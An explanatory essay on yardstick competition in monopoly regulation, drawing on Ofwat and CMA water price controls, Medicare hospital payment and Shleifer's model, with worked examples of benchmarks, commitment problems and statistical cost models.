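# Yardstick Competition and Cost Benchmarking with Few Comparable Firms

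## Why regulators compare monopolies with one another

Yardstick competition is a method of regulating monopolies. A regulator decides what one firm may collect from its customers, or how well it must perform, by looking at the results of similar firms elsewhere. Governments have applied it, with varying strictness, to water companies, electricity networks and hospitals. They usually do so because they do not know what an efficient firm would spend.

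Sixteen regional companies supply most of the water in England and Wales, and households cannot switch between them. Ofwat, the water regulator, therefore sets a price control every five years, which limits how much revenue each company may collect. In December 2024 it allowed Southern Water, in the south of England, £6.47 billion for 2025 to 2030, which would raise the average household bill from £420 a year to £620. Southern rejected the decision and asked for £7.42 billion, with bills averaging £710. The dispute went to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the public body that rehears such cases, and the CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026) set the figure at £6.65 billion. Four other companies also disputed their price controls. Together the five asked for £2.7 billion more than the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed, and they got 17% of that increase. Northumbrian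 Water ended up with slightly less confirmed revenue than Ofwat had allowed it.

Neither authority could look up what Southern needed. A water company's costs can be high for good reasons, such as old pipes, scattered customers or a coastline that makes wastewater more expensive to treat (the CMA accepted a claim of this last kind). They can also be high because the company overpays its contractors or puts off repairs until something bursts. The managers have a fair idea which explanation is right, but the regulator has to work from the accounts, and either explanation can produce the same total. Economists divide the problem in two. The regulator does not know the firm's true circumstances (adverse selection), and it cannot observe how hard the managers are trying (moral hazard).

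A regulator can learn only a limited amount by asking a company what it needs to spend, because the company's income depends on the answer. The CMA noted that the companies disputing Ofwat's decision had an incentive to raise only the points that hurt them. Ofwat had tried to get better answers by grading companies' business plans for ambition. It cut the allowed returns of companies whose plans fell short and restored the money if the plans improved. According to the CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 6* (2026), the government now wants to scrap this grading so that companies have no reason to bid for less investment than they need. A regulator can therefore push companies to understate their needs or let them overstate them, and it is hard to tell from outside which has happened.

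The CMA found a lack of robust evidence even on the condition of the companies' assets and how much investment they require. When companies sent in further proposals for ageing assets in the spring of 2026, Ofwat (2026) asked an outside adviser, Baringa, whether there was evidence of a problem.

### Repaying costs and fixing prices

One response is to give up on finding the efficient cost and repay whatever the firm spends, plus a return for its investors. In *Yardstick competition*, a study for the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) treat this as the traditional method of regulation and judge that it gives firms no incentive to produce more cheaply. Suppose a company spends £100 million a year and could do the same work for £90 million, but only after a year of arguments with suppliers and staff. If customers repay all its costs, they save £10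 million a year when it makes the change, and its shareholders gain nothing.

Until 1983, Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, paid hospitals what they had spent on its patients, so a hospital that spent more received more. Hospital costs rose much faster than general inflation, partly because of this payment method.

A fixed price gives the company an incentive to cut its costs. If the regulator lets it collect £100 million a year for five years whatever it spends, and it finds a way to save £10 million a year, it keeps that saving for the rest of the period. It also bears the loss if its costs rise. The common British form is a price cap, which lets prices rise with inflation less a set percentage for expected efficiency gains.

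The regulator still has to choose the £100 million figure. If it is too high, customers pay for waste or windfall profits. If it is too low, the company may be unable to finance its investment, or may save money by letting the service decay. The obvious basis for the figure is the company's own past spending, but using it brings back much of the old problem of weak incentives to cut costs. If the company makes its £10 million saving in the last year of a price control, it keeps the saving for one year before the regulator lowers the next five years' allowance to match. A sensible manager would therefore delay the saving by a few months, until after the reset.

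### A price drawn from other firms

Under yardstick competition, the regulator bases a company's allowance on spending the company does not control, that of its comparators. These are independently run firms whose costs or performance the regulator can use to judge the company. The company keeps what it saves because cutting its own costs does not lower its allowance, and the allowance still follows what the work costs in practice. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, gave the idea its modern form and showed that identical firms under such a rule would each cut costs to the socially efficient level.

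Comparing monopolies is attractive because the regulator has to understand so little. Canoy and colleagues give the example of a cheaper technique that becomes available to every firm without the regulator's knowledge. Firms that compete against each other's costs will adopt it, their reported costs will gradually fall, and the regulator can lower the standard without ever learning what the technique was. If a common shock, such as a jump in energy prices, raises every firm's costs, the benchmark rises too. This depends on costs moving together, so comparison does not help the regulator with a misfortune or an opportunity that affects only one firm.

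The largest example is the payment system Medicare adopted to replace repaying hospitals for their costs. Shleifer described it as very similar to the scheme in his 1985 paper. Since 1983, Medicare has paid most hospitals a predetermined sum for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. *Hospital Reimbursement under Medicare* describes a three-year transition from rates based on each hospital's own costs to national rates.

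*Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, was updated in November 2025 and gives the base rates for 2026 as $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital. Medicare adjusts these rates for local wages, then multiplies them by a weight for whichever of 772 categories the patient falls into. The weight reflects how costly such patients are compared with patients in general. Where wages are average, a hospital receives $14,554 for a stay with a weight of 2, before any special additions. It keeps the difference if it treats the patient for $13,000 and normally bears the loss if it spends $16,000, although Medicare shares the cost of extraordinarily expensive stays.

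Medicare's rule is still looser than Shleifer's. Medicare uses comparisons among hospitals to set the weights and the wage adjustment, but the general level of payment changes each year mainly with the prices of what hospitals buy and with estimated productivity. No formula resets it to hospitals' average actual cost, and the gap between payments and costs has become wide. MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026) reports a margin of –12.1% on traditional Medicare patients in 2024, which means that hospitals' costs exceeded their payments by about an eighth. If Medicare had paid each hospital the average current cost of its peers, hospitals as a group would have roughly broken even.

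Hospitals responded to fixed payment. Freiman, Ellis and McGuire (1989) studied psychiatric patients in general hospitals without specialised psychiatric units and found that stays at not-for-profit hospitals were 10% to 20% shorter two years after the switch. For-profit hospitals cut stays somewhat more. Stays fell fastest in the months around each hospital's changeover and began falling just before it, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to a general trend in medicine.

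Shorter stays do not necessarily make care cheaper, however. Newhouse and Byrne (1988) counted all Medicare patients, including those in hospitals and units exempt from the new system, and found that the average stay rose between 1981 and 1984, then fell below its 1981 level in 1985. More patients were staying over 60 days. This is consistent with ordinary hospitals moving their longest-staying patients to places that Medicare still paid in the old way. Medicare now pays less for a stay when a hospital transfers a patient unusually early. The effect on patients' health is also a concern. *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* found that the timing of deaths changed, with a larger share occurring in hospital where the new system had lowered a hospital's average price.

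### Targets for performance

A firm that keeps every pound it saves may cut costs by providing worse service, so regulators also compare the service firms deliver. *Can Yardstick Competition Reduce Waiting Times?* uses a mathematical model of queues to study this problem in settings such as emergency departments. When the regulator compares providers on cost alone, patients wait inefficiently long because providers earn nothing for the extra expense of faster service. Basing payment on speed of service as well can correct this.

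Medicare already uses a similar comparison for safety. It ranks hospitals on infections, falls and other preventable harm, and generally cuts inpatient payments by 1% for the quarter with the highest rates. Because the penalty depends only on rank, a quarter of hospitals fall into the bottom group every year, regardless of how well hospitals perform overall.

Ofwat compares companies to set both how much they may spend and how well they must perform. It sets targets for measures such as supply interruptions and sewer flooding. Companies that miss them return money to customers, and companies that beat them can earn more. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation*, an entry in an online reference work for regulators, recommends broad measures that firms can influence, such as cost per kilowatt-hour, over narrow ones such as line maintenance cost per kilowatt-hour.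 Under a broad measure, a company can spend more on equipment to save on repairs, whereas a narrow one would penalize some sensible trade-offs between the two.

### Formulas and judgements

Benchmarking means measuring firms against each other. It becomes yardstick competition when money or binding targets depend on the result, though how directly they depend on it varies widely. In the strictest form, the regulator commits in advance to a formula that sets each firm's revenue from the other firms' costs. In the loosest form, the regulator publishes a league table and hopes that embarrassment will make firms improve. Canoy and colleagues think this may work on public bodies whose staff care about professional standards.

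Most real systems fall between these extremes, and the same word can describe systems with very different amounts of discretion. MedPAC identifies a group of "relatively efficient" hospitals, which kept costs relatively low and quality relatively high over a baseline period. Their median margin in 2024 was –1%, against –12.1% for hospitals overall. The commission uses this comparison when advising Congress on how much payments should rise, but it does not set any hospital's payment.

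British water regulation combines cost comparisons with judgement. Ofwat estimates most of a company's routine costs with statistical models of all the companies' spending. It then expects less efficient companies to catch up with the upper quartile, the level of efficiency that a quarter of companies reach or beat. Ofwat also adjusts for circumstances the models miss, and its staff directly examine projects that have no good equivalent elsewhere. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) rebuilt the models in 2026 but kept the upper quartile, and described that choice as a judgement on the available evidence. Water UK, the companies' trade association, had urged the CMA's panel to deal with shortcomings in the new models before making its decision. The government plans to replace Ofwat with a regulator whose teams would know individual companies closely.

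Shleifer's result applies to a rule that firms can predict and cannot influence. Water companies, however, can reasonably hope to gain something by arguing with the regulator about its models and adjustments. The water industry's experience is therefore imperfect evidence of how Shleifer's rule would work.

### When firms are few

Medicare paid 3,095 hospitals fixed inpatient rates in 2024, so one badly run or unusually located hospital hardly affects what the others receive. Even so, it paid another 1,370 small hospitals, most of them rural, according to their own costs. England and Wales have 16 water companies, and only ten of them also treat sewage, so a single unusual company can shift the benchmark for everyone. A country with one high-voltage electricity grid operator has no domestic company to compare it with.

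Comparison needs firms that are alike. If one company serves a dense city and another serves scattered villages, the gap between their costs is a poor measure of how well they are managed, and with few firms the regulator has little data from which to estimate how much it should cost to serve the villages. Comparison also needs enough firms that one company's bad luck or creative accounting is not mistaken for the normal level of costs. The CMA lists differences between companies and the limited number of comparators among the reasons why Ofwat cannot rely purely on comparison.

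The firms also have to be independent. Two companies under one owner, as after a water merger, no longer provide two independent measures of cost, and a small group of separate companies may find it easy to agree to limit their efforts to cut costs. The regulator may also have to defend its figures in court, where a company that lost money because of a comparison will have a strong reason to challenge it.

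There are also few frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Could a regulator that does not know how much safety is achievable, or what it should cost, set credible standards for each developer by comparing it with the others?

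## Tying one firm's price to other firms' costs

Whether comparison can discipline a firm depends first on the rule that turns other firms' results into that firm's revenue. Shleifer worked out such a rule for a simplified industry, and *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) restates it. In this industry, several identical monopolists each serve a separate market. Each can lower its unit cost, meaning the cost of supplying one more unit, by spending money on better equipment or methods, and each further reduction is more expensive than the last. The regulator does not know what a given reduction costs or how much customers would buy at different prices, but it can later see from each firm's accounts the unit cost the firm reached and what it spent to get there.

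The regulator announces in advance that a firm's price will equal the mean of the other firms' unit costs. The firm will also receive a lump-sum transfer equal to the mean of what the other firms spent on reducing their costs. The Dutch study *Yardstick competition* describes each firm as competing with a "shadow" firm built from all the other firms in the industry.

To see why this produces the right amount of effort, let c be the firm's unit cost, F(c) the spending needed to reach it, p the price, Q(p) the quantity customers buy at that price, and T the transfer. The firm's profit is

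(p − c) × Q(p) + T − F(c)

The firm can choose only its unit cost c, because p and T come from other firms' accounts. Cutting c by a penny saves a penny on each unit sold, so the firm keeps cutting until the next penny would cost as much to remove as it saves across all sales, which is where −F′(c) = Q(p).

In the socially efficient outcome, price equals unit cost and each firm keeps reducing its unit cost until −F′(c) = Q(c). Identical firms under identical rules end up with the same unit cost, so the mean of the others' costs equals the firm's own. Price then equals unit cost, and the firm stops reducing its cost at the efficient point. Each firm breaks even (after a normal return to its investors) because the price covers its unit cost and the transfer covers its spending. Armstrong and Sappington state that this is the only outcome in which all the firms behave alike and none could do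 better by acting differently on its own, provided they do not collude.

Neither the price nor the transfer can depend on the firm's own figures. If the regulator repaid a firm's own spending on cutting costs and also let it keep the savings, the firm would profit from spending £200 to save £100. Without a transfer, a price equal to unit cost would not cover this spending. A regulator with no public money for transfers can instead set the price at the other firms' average total cost, which includes the spending. The price then exceeds the cost of one more unit, so customers buy somewhat less than would be ideal.

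### Two firms selling 100 units each

Suppose firms A and B each sell 100 units whatever the price. Unit cost starts at £10, and cutting it by £x costs each firm £25x² in total. The cut saves £100x, so the net gain is 100x − 25x², which is largest when 100 = 50x, or x = 2. Unit cost then falls to £8, the firm spends £100 to achieve this, and its total cost drops from £1,000 to £900.

Under Shleifer's rule, A receives B's unit cost of £8 on each of its 100 units, plus a transfer of £100. Its revenue is therefore £900 and it breaks even, as does B. If A's managers cut its unit cost by only £1, its total cost is £925 but its revenue is still £900, so it loses £25. If they cut it by £3, A also loses £25, because lowering the unit cost to £7 requires spending £225.

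A's best choice does not depend on B cutting its costs, either. If B does nothing, A receives £10 a unit and no transfer. A still does best by cutting its unit cost by £2, and makes a profit of £100.

Now suppose A has a handicap that the regulator cannot see, such as corrosive soil that adds £1 to the cost of every unit. A spends £100 to cut its unit cost from £11 to £9, which brings its total cost to £1,000. Its revenue is based on B's costs and is still £900, so it loses £100. B receives A's £9 a unit plus the £100 transfer, against a total cost of £900, and gains £100. Both firms still cut their unit costs by £2, because another pound off the unit cost is still worth £100 to each of them.

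The regulator has set both prices wrongly without weakening either firm's incentive to cut costs. Together, customers pay £1,900, which equals the two firms' combined costs, but B's customers are paying the extra costs caused by A's soil.

Adding comparators protects ordinary firms' customers from the effect of A's unusual costs, but it does not reduce A's loss. With ten firms, nine of them ordinary, A would still receive £8 a unit and lose £100, while the other nine would gain about £11 each.

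So when output is fixed, having few or unlike firms makes the price level less fair, which makes the rule less credible. Some firms profit and others lose for reasons unrelated to effort, and the losers have good grounds for contesting the result. If customers respond to prices, the incentive to cut costs suffers too. If B's price of £9 reduced its sales to 90 units, cutting its unit cost by £1 would save only £90, and its best cut would be £1.80. Armstrong and Sappington expect hardship for some firms, large profits for others and the wrong amount of spending on cost reduction when a regulator fails to adjust for firms' circumstances.

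### Shocks that firms share, and those they do not

Suppose instead that an energy price rise adds £1 to both firms' unit costs. After their cuts, each firm has a unit cost of £9, receives a price of £9, and breaks even. Under a price fixed in advance at £8, each would have lost £100 through no fault of its own. Economists call this kind of comparison relative performance evaluation.

If the energy price rise affects only A, perhaps because B had a long-term supply contract, the outcome is the same as with the corrosive soil: A loses £100, and B gains £100 without doing anything to earn it. A fixed price would have left B's profit unchanged. Comparison therefore exposes each firm to cost shocks that affect only its comparators. Partly shared shocks cause a milder problem. If A pumps its water uphill and uses twice as much energy as B, an energy price rise that adds £1 a unit to B's costs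 adds £2 to A's, and the comparison compensates A for only half of its extra cost.

Shleifer's rule steadies profits more when there are more firms. Suppose each firm's cost varies with a shared shock and an independent private shock, and the private shocks have the same variance for every firm. The rule then makes profits steadier than a fixed price does only if the shared shock accounts for more than 1/n of the variance in a firm's cost, where n is the number of firms. This threshold is about 6% with 16 firms and 50% with two.

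A regulator can let a firm's price follow only part of the change in a comparator's cost. If two firms, A and B, face equally large shared and private cost shocks, the regulator could move A's price by half of any unexpected change in B's cost. The variance of A's profit would then be a quarter lower than if the price were fixed or moved by the full change.

Armstrong and Sappington argue more generally that when costs are uncertain and firms dislike risk, Shleifer's full rule exposes firms to too much risk. The ideal outcome cannot usually be achieved in this case, but it is still generally best to base a firm's reward partly on other firms' performance.

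### Correcting for visible differences

Shleifer's rule also extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Let z measure some circumstance, such as the share of a firm's pipes in corrosive soil, and let b be the amount that one unit of z adds to unit cost. The corrected price is

mean of the other firms' unit costs + b × (the firm's own z − mean of the others' z)

If all of A's pipes lie in bad soil, none of B's do, and b is £1, then A's price rises from £8 to £9 and B's falls from £9 to £8, so both break even again.

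Adjusting for differences between firms only works for circumstances a firm cannot change. If the regulator allowed more for old pipes, a firm would have a reason to keep them, because replacing them would lower its future allowance. A company may also have low running costs today because its customers paid for expensive equipment ten years ago, and *Yardstick competition* reports that regulators often struggle to correct adequately for such differences.

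The regulator also needs to know b, which it cannot learn from two firms. The £1 gap between A's £9 and B's £8 could come entirely from soil, half from soil and half from waste by A's managers, or entirely from waste. If soil actually adds £1 but the regulator assumes 50p as a compromise, it sets both prices at £8.50, and A loses £50 while B gains £50. Regulators usually estimate b from many firms' costs, but needing this estimate weakens the appeal of a method that was supposed to require little understanding of the firms.

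### The average, the upper quartile or the best firm

Shleifer's benchmark is an average, but a regulator can require firms to match a better performer. Suppose five firms each sell 100 units and have unit costs of £7, £7.50, £8, £8.50 and £9 after spending on cost reduction. The regulator repays that spending separately through the transfer. If it pays every firm the average unit cost of £8, the lowest-cost firm gains £100, the highest-cost firm loses £100, and the industry breaks even. If it pays the upper quartile, here £7.50, the industry loses £250 in total. If it pays the best firm's £7, the industry loses £500 and no firm makes a profit.

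A harsher benchmark does not in itself give a firm a stronger reason to cut its costs. A firm keeps each pound it saves as long as it cannot influence the benchmark, whatever its level. *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that in theory any credible and achievable target should give firms enough incentive. The choice of benchmark mainly affects how money is divided between customers and firms. If the cost gaps between the five firms reflect waste, customers fund some of it when prices are set at the average cost. But setting prices at the best firm's cost takes £500 from an industry in which every firm is already efficient if the gaps reflect soil and hills.

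The best-firm benchmark also weakens the lowest-cost firm's incentive to cut costs. That firm's price is based on its own unit cost of £7, so if it saves another 50p, its allowance falls by 50p at the next reset. It is almost like a monopoly whose costs the regulator repays. An upper-quartile benchmark creates the same problem for the firm at £7.50 instead. The regulator can avoid this by leaving each firm out of its own benchmark, which makes a large difference when there are few firms. Under the best-firm benchmark, the £7 firm's price would then be £7.50, the cost of its nearest rival.

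British regulators nevertheless preferred demanding benchmarks. Oxera attributes this partly to the large savings available after privatisation and partly to political pressure on regulators to look tough. Ofwat's head said comparison had helped bring water companies' operating costs in 2000/01 to their lowest level in real terms since privatisation. This is weak evidence for a frontier benchmark in particular, because new private owners had reasons to cut costs under any fixed price.

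Several electricity distributors asked the energy regulator, Ofgem, to use the average instead. Their case grew stronger with time. In Shleifer's model, identical firms should all arrive at the same cost, but large differences remained among the distributors after two decades of regulation. Some of the gap may have been persistent inefficiency. Oxera worried that as firms make the easy savings, errors in the data and differences in local conditions account for more of the remaining gap, and that a frontier benchmark treats the whole gap as inefficiency.

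An upper quartile is a reasonable compromise when the regulator believes some of the gap is waste but does not know how much. It does not depend on the single lowest figure, which may belong to a firm with easy terrain or unusual accounts. But Shleifer's model provides no basis for choosing the best quarter over the best third.

### Some weight on the firm's own cost

A regulator worried about hidden handicaps can let a firm's price partly follow its own cost. It may also do this by accident, by using an industry average that includes the firm. In a two-firm industry, A's own unit cost would then make up half of its price, so A would keep only £50 of every £100 it saved. If the transfer were still based on B's spending alone, A would bear the full cost of its own effort, and its best cut would fall from £2 to £1. With 16 firms, the same mistake would reduce the cut only to about £1.88.

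The table returns to the two original firms, with A on corrosive soil, and shows what happens as the regulator deliberately raises this weight.

| Weight on own unit cost | Cut each firm makes | B's total cost | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £2.00 | £900.00 | £100 |
| 25% | £1.50 | £906.25 | £75 |
| 50% | £1.00 | £925.00 | £50 |
| 100% | none | £1,000.00 | none |

Raising the weight from zero to 25% reduces A's undeserved loss by £25 and adds £6.25 to each firm's costs. Raising it from 25% to 50% reduces the loss by another £25 but adds another £18.75 to each firm's costs. A small weight therefore protects against differences the regulator has missed at little cost, but further increases add more to costs for the same protection.

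The regulator could restore the full £2 cut by sharing the firm's own spending in the same proportion as the savings, since both would then be scaled down equally. This works only for effort that appears in the accounts, which excludes a manager's months of unpleasant negotiation with suppliers.

Armstrong and Sappington derive partial weights differently, for a single firm whose regulator cannot pay transfers. If the firm cannot control its costs, price should follow them so that customers buy the right amount. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the regulator can fix the price to give the firm the strongest possible incentive to cut costs. Between these two cases, price should partly follow cost.

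A regulator can also let each firm choose between a fixed price and a price that partly follows its own cost. A firm that knows it can make large savings will take the fixed price. Armstrong and Sappington cite a worked example by Rogerson in which offering just two options, a fixed price and full cost reimbursement, achieved at least three-quarters of what the best possible policy could.

### Would the regulator let a firm fail?

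This arithmetic assumes that A absorbs its £100 loss. But A is the only supplier in its region, so if it cannot pay its lenders, the regulator will come under heavy pressure to raise A's allowance.

Suppose everyone expects the regulator to top up any firm that makes a loss until it breaks even. The lowest total cost A can reach is £1,000, and Shleifer's rule gives it £900. A will only break even whether it cuts its unit cost by £2 or not at all, so it has no reason to make the effort. The hidden handicap did not affect A's incentive while the regulator kept to the rule, but it removes that incentive once A expects a rescue.

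This also harms B's customers. If A does not cut its costs, its unit cost stays at £11, so B receives £11 a unit. Customers and taxpayers together pay £2,200 for a service that two efficient firms would provide for £1,900.

Refusing to rescue A would preserve the incentive, but it would punish a well-run company for costs caused by its soil, because the regulator can see A's loss but not the cause. The threat to refuse a rescue is easier to believe if shareholders can lose their money while the service continues under new owners, and if the regulator has corrected for differences between firms well enough that a large loss probably means bad management.

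A regulator may also be tempted to do the opposite and take away profits it had promised to leave. Once a firm has buried its pipes, it cannot dig them up to sell, so the regulator can lower prices without losing the service. Armstrong and Sappington explain that a firm expecting this will invest too little. A legal right to a fixed return on assets would reassure the firm, but it would reward useless projects as generously as useful ones. The regulator could pay only for assets that turn out to be needed, but a sensible investment can become unnecessary when demand changes, and the regulator would regain discretion by deciding which assets are needed. Repeated dealings with the regulator give the firm some protection, because it can refuse to keep expanding after losing money this way.

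Swedish electricity distribution provides some evidence on how firms respond to a scheme they do not believe in. In *A Dynamic Model for Firm-Response to Non-Credible Incentive Regulation Regimes*, Agrell and Grifell-Tatjé (2016) modelled firms whose efforts depend partly on the risk that the regulator's method will fail, and examined 128 distributors between 2000 and 2006. Productivity slowed sharply, and profitability and efficiency deteriorated, around the launch and the end of a method that lacked credibility.

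In 2003, Sweden adopted engineering norm models, which judge a distributor against a calculated network instead of its peers. Jamasb and Söderberg studied 138 network concession holders from 2000 to 2007 in *The effects of average norm model regulation*. They found that the models represented real networks poorly and that firms that performed better than their norm tended to behave opportunistically. Sweden's experience is good evidence that credibility matters, but it does not test Shleifer's rule. It is also hard to separate the effects of firms' disbelief in the method from those of its poor fit.

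### When better information discourages investment

Comparing firms can make a regulator more tempted to take away their profits, because it can see how large those profits are. Suppose A and B have each spent £100 on reaching a unit cost of £8, and the regulator made no promise beforehand. It sees from both sets of accounts that £8 a unit will keep the service running, and it pays exactly that. Each firm loses its £100, and neither would have spent the money if it had foreseen this. A regulator with only one firm to look at might have been unsure whether the true figure was £8 or £9. It would have allowed more than £8 to be safe, and the excess could have paid for the investment.

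Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, showed that yardstick competition may discourage investment that makes efficient operation possible. Limiting the regulator's information may even be best.

Sobel also found that comparison does not help if lump-sum payments are costless and the regulator does not care who ends up with the money. Such a regulator could pay a single firm the full social benefit of its effort, and the firm would then choose the efficient effort without any comparator. By this account, comparison is valuable because it limits what customers must pay for efficiency. Most regulators care a great deal about that, so the result gives them little reason to avoid yardstick competition.

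The type of investment matters too. Dalen's *Yardstick Competition and Investment Incentives* (1998) also assumed a regulator that cannot commit itself before firms invest, and found that comparison strengthens the incentive for investments that help only the firm making them. Comparison reveals what firms' costs have in common, but each firm still knows more than the regulator about what is specific to it and can profit from that knowledge.

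Yardstick pricing gives a firm less reason to make investments that also lower other firms' costs, even if the regulator keeps its promises. Suppose half of any reduction in A's unit cost spills over to B, perhaps because B copies A's new technique. For each £1 that A cuts from its unit cost, B's unit cost falls by 50p, and so does A's price. A therefore keeps only half of what it saves, and its most profitable cut is £1. Under a fixed price it would cut by £2. The efficient cut, counting B's savings too, is £3.

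The Dutch study *Yardstick competition* argues that Dalen and Sobel both neglect the discipline that competition imposes on managers, and that firms can keep their gains until the regulator next revises prices. It concludes that yardstick competition will probably improve long-run efficiency but shift effort from shared innovations to private ones. The delay before the next revision protects investments that pay off within a few years, but gives much less protection to a reservoir or to research whose results other companies can copy immediately.

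### Managing with short-term contracts

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, reached a more encouraging result about a different commitment problem. In their model, each firm has either a high or a low cost, which it cannot change. The regulator does not know which firms have low costs and can offer contracts for only one period at a time. A firm that admits to a low cost today can expect a lower price in every later period, so it has a reason to exaggerate its cost. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

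The regulator can overcome the ratchet effect if the two firms' costs are correlated. Suppose unit cost is equally likely to be £8 or £9, each firm sells 100 units a year under five annual contracts, and there is an 80% chance that both firms have the same cost. Ignoring interest, a low-cost firm that claims £9 would gain £100 a year, or £500 in total. In the first year, the regulator therefore fines a firm that reports the high cost £667 if the other firm reports the low one, and pays it a bonus of £167 if the other firm also reports the high one. An honest high-cost firm has an 80% chance of getting the bonus and breaks even on average. A low-cost firm that lies has an 80% chance of paying the fine, and its average loss of £500 cancels out its gain from lying. From the second year, the regulator repays each firm's reported cost, with no fine or bonus.

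The regulator need not promise anything about later years. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that the scheme works with any degree of correlation and over any number of periods. They suggest this could help explain why regulators often repay costs and rarely use yardstick contracts, since one test at the start is enough.

But the fines grow quickly as the firms become less alike. If the chance of matching costs is 55% instead of 80%, the first-year fine rises to £2,750, about three times what the high-cost firm spends in a year. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that a long-term contract can spread this burden, here into a possible fine of £550 in each of the five years. The contract still works if the regulator can renegotiate it, provided the firm cannot leave it. Under a long-term contract, the possibility that a firm with correlated costs will enter the market later can even replace an existing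 comparator.

Faure-Grimaud and Reiche play down the problem of risk, arguing that large firms have well-diversified shareholders. That argument is weaker for a heavily indebted utility that may be unable to pay the fine. They also acknowledge that such schemes may work badly when firms have to invest before the regulator sets its terms, so their result does not resolve Sobel's objection. Armstrong and Sappington point out that honest reporting is only one possible outcome of these schemes. If two low-cost firms both claim high costs, both collect the bonus.

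## Adjusting costs for differences between firms

To correct a price for corrosive soil, a regulator has to know how much the soil adds to costs, and it cannot work this out from two firms. With more firms, it can estimate the amount by regression, a statistical method that finds the equation that best fits a set of observations. Ofwat uses regression to calculate efficiency scores from the accounts of dissimilar water companies.

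The regulator first chooses cost drivers, the measurable circumstances that raise or lower costs. It then fits an equation that links cost to those drivers across all the companies. Suppose the equation predicts a cost of £2 million a year plus £10,000 for every kilometre of pipe. A company with 1,000 kilometres of pipe has a predicted cost of £12 million. If it spent £13.2 million, its efficiency score is 13.2 ÷ 12, or 1.10. A score below 1 means that a company spent less than the equation predicts.

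The regulator then applies an efficiency benchmark. If a quarter of the companies score 0.95 or lower, the upper quartile is 0.95, and the company's allowance is 95% of £12 million, or £11.4 million. The company has to cut its costs by £1.8 million to avoid a loss.

The unexplained £1.2 million difference between the company's actual and predicted costs may be due to bad management, but it may also be due to hills, a dry summer or a change in accounting. Because the equation includes only pipe length, the calculation treats every other cause as inefficiency. The regulator can add a measure of hilliness, but each extra driver means estimating another coefficient from a small sample. An equation with as many coefficients as companies would fit one year's costs perfectly and show no inefficiency.

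### Frontier methods

Regression compares a company with a typical one. Data envelopment analysis instead asks how cheaply some mixture of the other companies could do the same work. Suppose three companies each spend £10 million. A serves 100,000 homes through 1,000 km of pipe, B serves 50,000 through 2,000 km, and C serves 60,000 through 1,200 km. Forty per cent of A plus 40% of B would serve as many homes as C, through as much pipe, for £8 million. C's score is therefore 0.8. (Here 1 is the best possible score.)

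The method needs no assumption about the shape of the equation, but it works badly with small samples. A and B both score 1, perhaps only because no other company resembles them. Each driver the analyst adds leaves more companies without a close match. A common rule of thumb is to have at least three companies for each input and output, so comparing cost with five drivers would require 18. The basic method also makes no allowance for luck, so one company's unusually low costs in a single year can lower the other companies' scores.

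Stochastic frontier analysis allows for luck by splitting the unexplained difference in cost into a random part, which can raise or lower cost, and inefficiency, which can only raise it. Luck should spread companies evenly around the frontier, while inefficiency should produce a longer tail of expensive ones, and the method uses this lopsidedness to tell them apart. The analyst has to assume a probability distribution for each part, and measuring lopsidedness takes many observations. With 17 companies, one expensive outlier can determine whether the method finds a lot of inefficiency or none. Following the same companies for several years helps if inefficiency persists, but the method may also count a permanent handicap as inefficiency if the cost drivers don't capture it.

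An upper-quartile benchmark is a cruder allowance for luck, since the regulator never estimates how much of any gap is chance.

### Ofwat's 31 models

For the 2024 price review, Ofwat used regression to set most of the allowance for base costs, the routine spending on things like maintenance and energy. Oxera's *CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026) puts the modelled part at about 80% of base costs and half of all spending. The data ran from 2011/12 to 2023/24 and, for water, covered 17 companies, counting Bristol separately from South West Water, which it is now part of. That makes a little over 200 observations, but a company's hills and pipes hardly change from one year to the next, so the data contain much less information than 200 independent observations would.

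Ofwat had 24 models for water and seven for wastewater. They covered the size of the network, how densely people live, how much pumping the terrain requires and how complex the treatment is. Often there were several reasonable ways to measure the same thing. Ofwat had three measures of population density, for example, and combined the results of models that used different ones, which limits the effect of any single bad choice.

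It also limits what a company can gain by arguing for a particular model. Severn Trent, for example, proposed 110 models in *Improving Ofwat's cost models for use at PR24* (2023) and presented them as more coherent in engineering terms and better at predicting costs.

Combining models does not correct an omission they all share. None of Ofwat's models included energy prices, which jumped in the early 2020s, and nearly every company began to look inefficient. The average score rose above 1.10, and even the upper quartile was 0.99, so Ofwat required less efficient companies to make a catch-up saving of only about 1%, compared with 6.5% and 4.6% in the previous two reviews. Ofwat added money for energy to the allowances separately, after the modelling.

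Customers can pay for an energy shock twice if the regulator leaves energy prices out of its cost model and adds the extra energy costs afterwards. Suppose such a model predicts £100 million for a company with £6 million of extra energy costs, and the upper-quartile company spends £99 million, including energy, for every £100 million predicted. The regulator deducts 1% and adds £6 million, allowing £105 million. A model that included energy prices would predict £106 million. The upper-quartile company's £99 million is about 7% below that, so the allowance would be £99 million. The first method allows £6 million more because the energy shock has already made the benchmark less demanding when the regulator adds the extra costs.

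### The CMA's replacement

The five companies that appealed complained about Ofwat's choice of cost drivers, the accuracy of its predictions and the upper-quartile benchmark. According to Oxera, which has advised South East Water, they mostly wanted incremental changes to the models. The CMA discarded all 31 models and built one for water and one for wastewater. *Base Costs Modelling*, a CMA working paper from December 2025, sets out the method.

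The CMA began with a list of candidate cost drivers that had an economic or engineering rationale. Some were so closely related that a regression could hardly separate their effects. For example, the number of properties a company serves and the length of its water mains have a correlation of about 97%. The CMA merged such drivers using principal component analysis, which replaces them with a weighted sum chosen to keep as much of their variation as possible. Combining properties and mains length into a single measure of size kept 98% of their variation.

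It then selected drivers by LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". This is a regression with a penalty for large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

sum of squared unexplained differences + λ × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

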